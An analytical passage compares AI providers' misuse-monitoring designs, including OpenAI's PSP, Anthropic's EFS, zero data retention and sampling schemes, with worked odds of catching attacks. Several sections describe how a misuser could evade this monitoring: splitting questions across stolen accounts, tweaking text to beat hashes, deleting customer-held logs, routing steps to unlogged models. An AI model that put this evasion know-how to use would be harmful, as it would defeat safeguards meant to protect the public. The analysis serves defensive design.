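This design combines selective logging with a random sample. EFS, with its rolling window of traffic, is much closer to blanket logging. The difference matters most for attacks split into harmless-looking pieces, such as the five questions about break-ins discussed earlier. Suppose the software needs at least two of the five questions to detect a connection, and each has the same independent chance of being logged.

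| Chance that each question is in the log | Chance that at least two of the five are |
|---|---|
| 1% (a small random sample) | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 100% (blanket logging) | 100% |

PSP could therefore find most such combinations if its classifiers refer about half of vaguely relevant requests, but very few if they refer only requests that look harmful. OpenAI could set a low threshold, since a false alarm only sends one more encrypted record to the customer's storage. But if the threshold is low enough, PSP's log for a security company would contain nearly everything its staff asked.

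After giving written notice, OpenAI can also withdraw ordinary ZDR for a particular customer and model and move the customer to one of two other arrangements. "Private Retention", formerly called "Eyes Off", keeps flagged requests and a sample in encrypted logs on OpenAI's own infrastructure, with no human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI can use "Safety Retention" when it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. This arrangement keeps only requests that the classifiers mark as possible violations, and OpenAI's staff may read them.

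In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said the two companies disagreed about who should hold the evidence. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Anthropic has since accepted much the same division with EFS. Gogia also said that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. A large bank can probably handle that work, but a company with a two-person security team may not find time to read its alerts.

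### Staff may be locked out, but software can still read

Under both schemes, the provider's staff can't see the text, but its software can. The monitoring software has to decrypt a conversation to analyze it, so the customer must give it access to the key. Encryption with the customer's own keys protects against someone who steals the disk and lets the customer revoke the key later, but it doesn't prevent the authorized software from reading the text.

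The promise about staff therefore depends partly on who controls the software. If an engineer changed the program to copy conversations into an error report, the customer's key would unlock them for that purpose too. Access rules, code review and audits make this less likely, but the customer has to trust the provider to enforce them.

Confidential computing reduces the need for trust. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and signs a statement identifying which program it is running, a step called attestation. The customer's key server checks the statement and releases the key only to an approved program. If the engineer altered the program, its identifying code would change and the server would not release the key.

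OpenAI is trying this approach for the models themselves, in a pilot that began on November 25. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them. The model still has to work on the text inside that hardware. A provider could run misuse monitoring in the same way and let only the alert leave the hardware.

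This would create new difficulties. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, listed trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Updates are difficult because every retrained classifier is a new program, which customers must either approve themselves or let the provider approve for them. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic retrained its classifier. If a bank had taken two weeks to approve the new version, it would have kept using the vulnerable one in the meantime.

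Alerts without text can also reveal information about a customer. If a drug company's account produces a severe alert about biology, OpenAI learns a little about the company's research, even if no one at OpenAI has read the company's text.

### Blanket logging with a different custodian

If all the invented provider's customers adopted EFS with a 30-day window, the same 3 billion requests would be stored as under a central blanket log, but in many places instead of one. Wells Fargo summarized the arrangement as "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection".

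Splitting the log among customers reduces the worst possible theft, but not necessarily the expected loss. Suppose a central log has a 1% chance each year of being stolen. If 1,000 customers hold equal shares of it, each with the same 1% chance of theft, about 10 will lose their share in an average year. The expected loss is still 1% of the data, but no single theft can take everything. If the average customer protects its log half as well as the provider would, the expected loss doubles. Large banks already guard records that are just as sensitive, so they would probably protect their logs better than the provider would.

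Employees may have less privacy under EFS than under ordinary ZDR. With EFS, the employer has a log of what its staff ask Claude and sets the access rules, whereas with ordinary ZDR it might have no record unless it had built a log itself. An employee who asks about a medical condition or how to report misconduct may worry more about their employer reading the question than about a stranger at Anthropic reading it.

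### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Under EFS, a customer that deliberately misuses Claude receives the Safety Case about its own activity. The announcement describes flags as going directly to the customer and does not mention a copy for Anthropic. A criminal company could learn from the alert which behavior the software had flagged, and change it. If Anthropic receives nothing, the chance of a proper response (r in the cost calculation) is close to zero for such a customer.

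PSP is better in this case because OpenAI also receives the category and severity and can suspend the account. But without the text, OpenAI can't easily tell a drug company's legitimate research from an attempt to make a weapon. A dishonest customer could also offer a plausible explanation and choose which conversations to show.

A dishonest customer could also tamper with its own log. Because it owns the storage, it could probably delete records or stop the monitoring software from reading them. OpenAI's index should at least show that a record has disappeared. A stronger design would also keep a short code computed from each record, so that the provider could detect alterations. It would suspend access when records went missing, though it still could not recover the deleted text.

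The providers protect themselves mainly by offering the schemes only to customers they have reason to trust. A company like Wells Fargo is unlikely to be a front for hackers. The risk is higher when the customer builds a product for others. In a statement that Anthropic published, the coding company Cognition said that customer data and identities would never leave Cognition. This appeals to Cognition's customers, but Anthropic must then rely on Cognition to recognize a user whom Anthropic has already banned elsewhere.

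### Stolen credentials and separate stores

Customer-held logs should work better against stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and wants to find the thief. The customer also knows whether the person whose key is in use at 3 a.m. is on vacation. Pogorelec mentions an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organizations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Software that can read several sessions is much more likely to detect this than a check on each request.

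The arrangement could still fail if the thief steals more than an API key. Someone with an administrator's password for the company's cloud account might be able to use Claude through that account and then delete the log. Storage that blocks deletion for 30 days would protect the log for that time, as long as the administrator can't turn off the block.

The hardest patterns to find are those spread over several customers. In the earlier example, one account in 100,000 belonged to an attacker, and each of the five questions made an attacker ten times as likely, so a log containing all five gave even odds that the account was an attacker's. Suppose the attacker instead asks two of the questions using a key stolen from one company and the other three using a key stolen from another.

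| What the software can compare | Odds that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|
| The first company's log (two questions) | 1 to 1,000 |
| The second company's log (three questions) | 1 to 100 |
| Both logs, if it knows they contain the same user | 1 to 1 |

Neither company would have much reason to investigate. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that serious misuse can involve several accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether the software can compare content from different customers. Monitoring under EFS is also split by platform, because Anthropic, Amazon and Google each run it on their own.

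Providers could recover some of this by sharing less than the full text. If the software in one store finds a fixed prompt that an attacker reuses, it could send a code computed from that prompt to every other store to check for matches. US banks run a similar check when FinCEN sends them the names of suspects. The provider could also use this method to search past records. When the hacked company sent in the password script on day 21, the provider could have the software in each customer's store search for it. Customers would have to agree to such searches, and the provider would need a rule for what to do about a match in a store that its staff cannot read.

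None of these stores would hold the requests of a thief who used a personal account and a credit card. Anthropic still has its own 30-day log for ordinary users of Fable 5, so it loses central access only to the requests of customers that qualify for a different arrangement.

### Other designs between the two

A provider can also keep a log that falls short of blanket logging. The percentages below use the running example of 100 million requests a day and a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate.

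| Design | Share of requests stored with text | What it recovers | What it still loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for storing | 1% | Four fifths of the harmful requests that the strict log misses | Requests reworded to get very low scores |
| Record an account after three flags | About 2% | What a suspicious user does next | Earlier requests and users who never trigger flags |
| Flags plus a 1% random sample | 1.1% | Estimates of common failures | Nearly all rare cases |
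| Scores or summaries of everything | None | Long histories of each account | Evidence that a person can check |
| Full logs for the most capable models only | Depends on the models' traffic | Misuse of those models | Misuse that moves to other models |

A provider that records accounts only after a flag needs a strict trigger to keep the volume of records low. Suppose each of the invented provider's accounts sends 20 harmless requests a day, 0.1% of which are falsely flagged, and the provider records everything from an account for 30 days after any flag. An account sends 600 requests in 30 days, so its chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. The provider would be recording nearly half its traffic at any time. If it required three flags within 30 days, it would record only about 2.3% of accounts. In reality, flags cluster among people such as security testers, so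 the provider would record fewer accounts, but it would record the same people almost permanently.

This design also misses whatever happened before the trigger. The Berkeley laboratory's Time Machine solved the same problem by keeping recent traffic from everyone and saving it when an alert arrived. An AI provider could keep all requests for one day and extend storage for any account that triggered enough flags. It would hold 100 million requests at any moment instead of 3 billion, and would have the flagged account's requests from the day before the warning and everything after it. It would still lose the start of an attack that went unflagged for a week.

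PSP's combination of flags and a random sample makes sense for checking the classifier, provided somebody labels the sample. Labeling is harder when the text is in hundreds of customers' storage and OpenAI's staff can't read it. The customers would have to label it, or OpenAI would have to trust other software to do so.

Scores stored without the text, which Anthropic already keeps for some ZDR customers, take up little space. At an assumed 100 bytes per request, the invented provider could keep two years of scores for all its traffic in 7.3 TB, less than the 30 TB it would need to store one month of short chats. Scores that rose over several months could justify a closer look at an account. But if the customer objected, neither side could check the original requests unless the customer had kept them.

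A score of 0.4 doesn't identify the password script either. A provider could identify it by storing a hash, a short code computed from the text. If the hacked company sent in an exact copy of the script, the codes would match and the provider could find the account that produced it. But changing even one character produces a different code, so a thief who renamed a variable would avoid a match.

Embeddings tolerate such changes, but much of the original text can be recovered from them. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. Summaries are easy for a reviewer to understand but can leave out too much. For example, "Wrote a script that tries many passwords on a login page" omits the detail that might prove a match or show that the user had permission. If the model that writes the summaries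 accepts a user's false story, the summary will repeat it, and nobody can check it against the original text.

### Different rules for different models and customers

Anthropic's 30-day rule applies only to what the company calls Covered Models, which are substantially more capable than earlier generations and carry more risk if misused. By late November, the six Covered Models were versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) can still use older Claude models without a log.

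This limits the loss of privacy to the models that could enable the most harm, which makes sense if a weaker model adds little to what a criminal can already do. It works less well when a weaker model is good enough. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's September report used the company's least capable models for weeks. An attacker can also use a covered model for the hard step and a model without a log for everything else, so the log contains only part of the project. The meaning of "substantial step up" also changes every time a new model comes out. Once models without logging can match Fable 5, Anthropic will have to decide whether it still belongs on the list.

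Rules can also depend on the customer. Suppose vetted businesses send 40% of the invented provider's traffic, and their requests are a tenth as likely to be harmful as everyone else's. If the provider stops logging them, it loses records of 40% of the traffic but only about 6% of the harmful requests. That is acceptable for most kinds of misuse, which is probably why both companies made their exceptions for large enterprises first. It is less acceptable for rare, severe harm, because a pharmaceutical company employee who wants to make a pathogen has more relevant skills than most people, access to a laboratory, and a plausible reason to ask about it.

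Anthropic does not treat vetting as a full substitute for logging. It selects its approved Mythos partners more strictly than Fable's customers, but the 30-day rule applies to both, and the temporary ZDR offer lists only the Fable models. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so a stolen Mythos account would be worth more to a thief.
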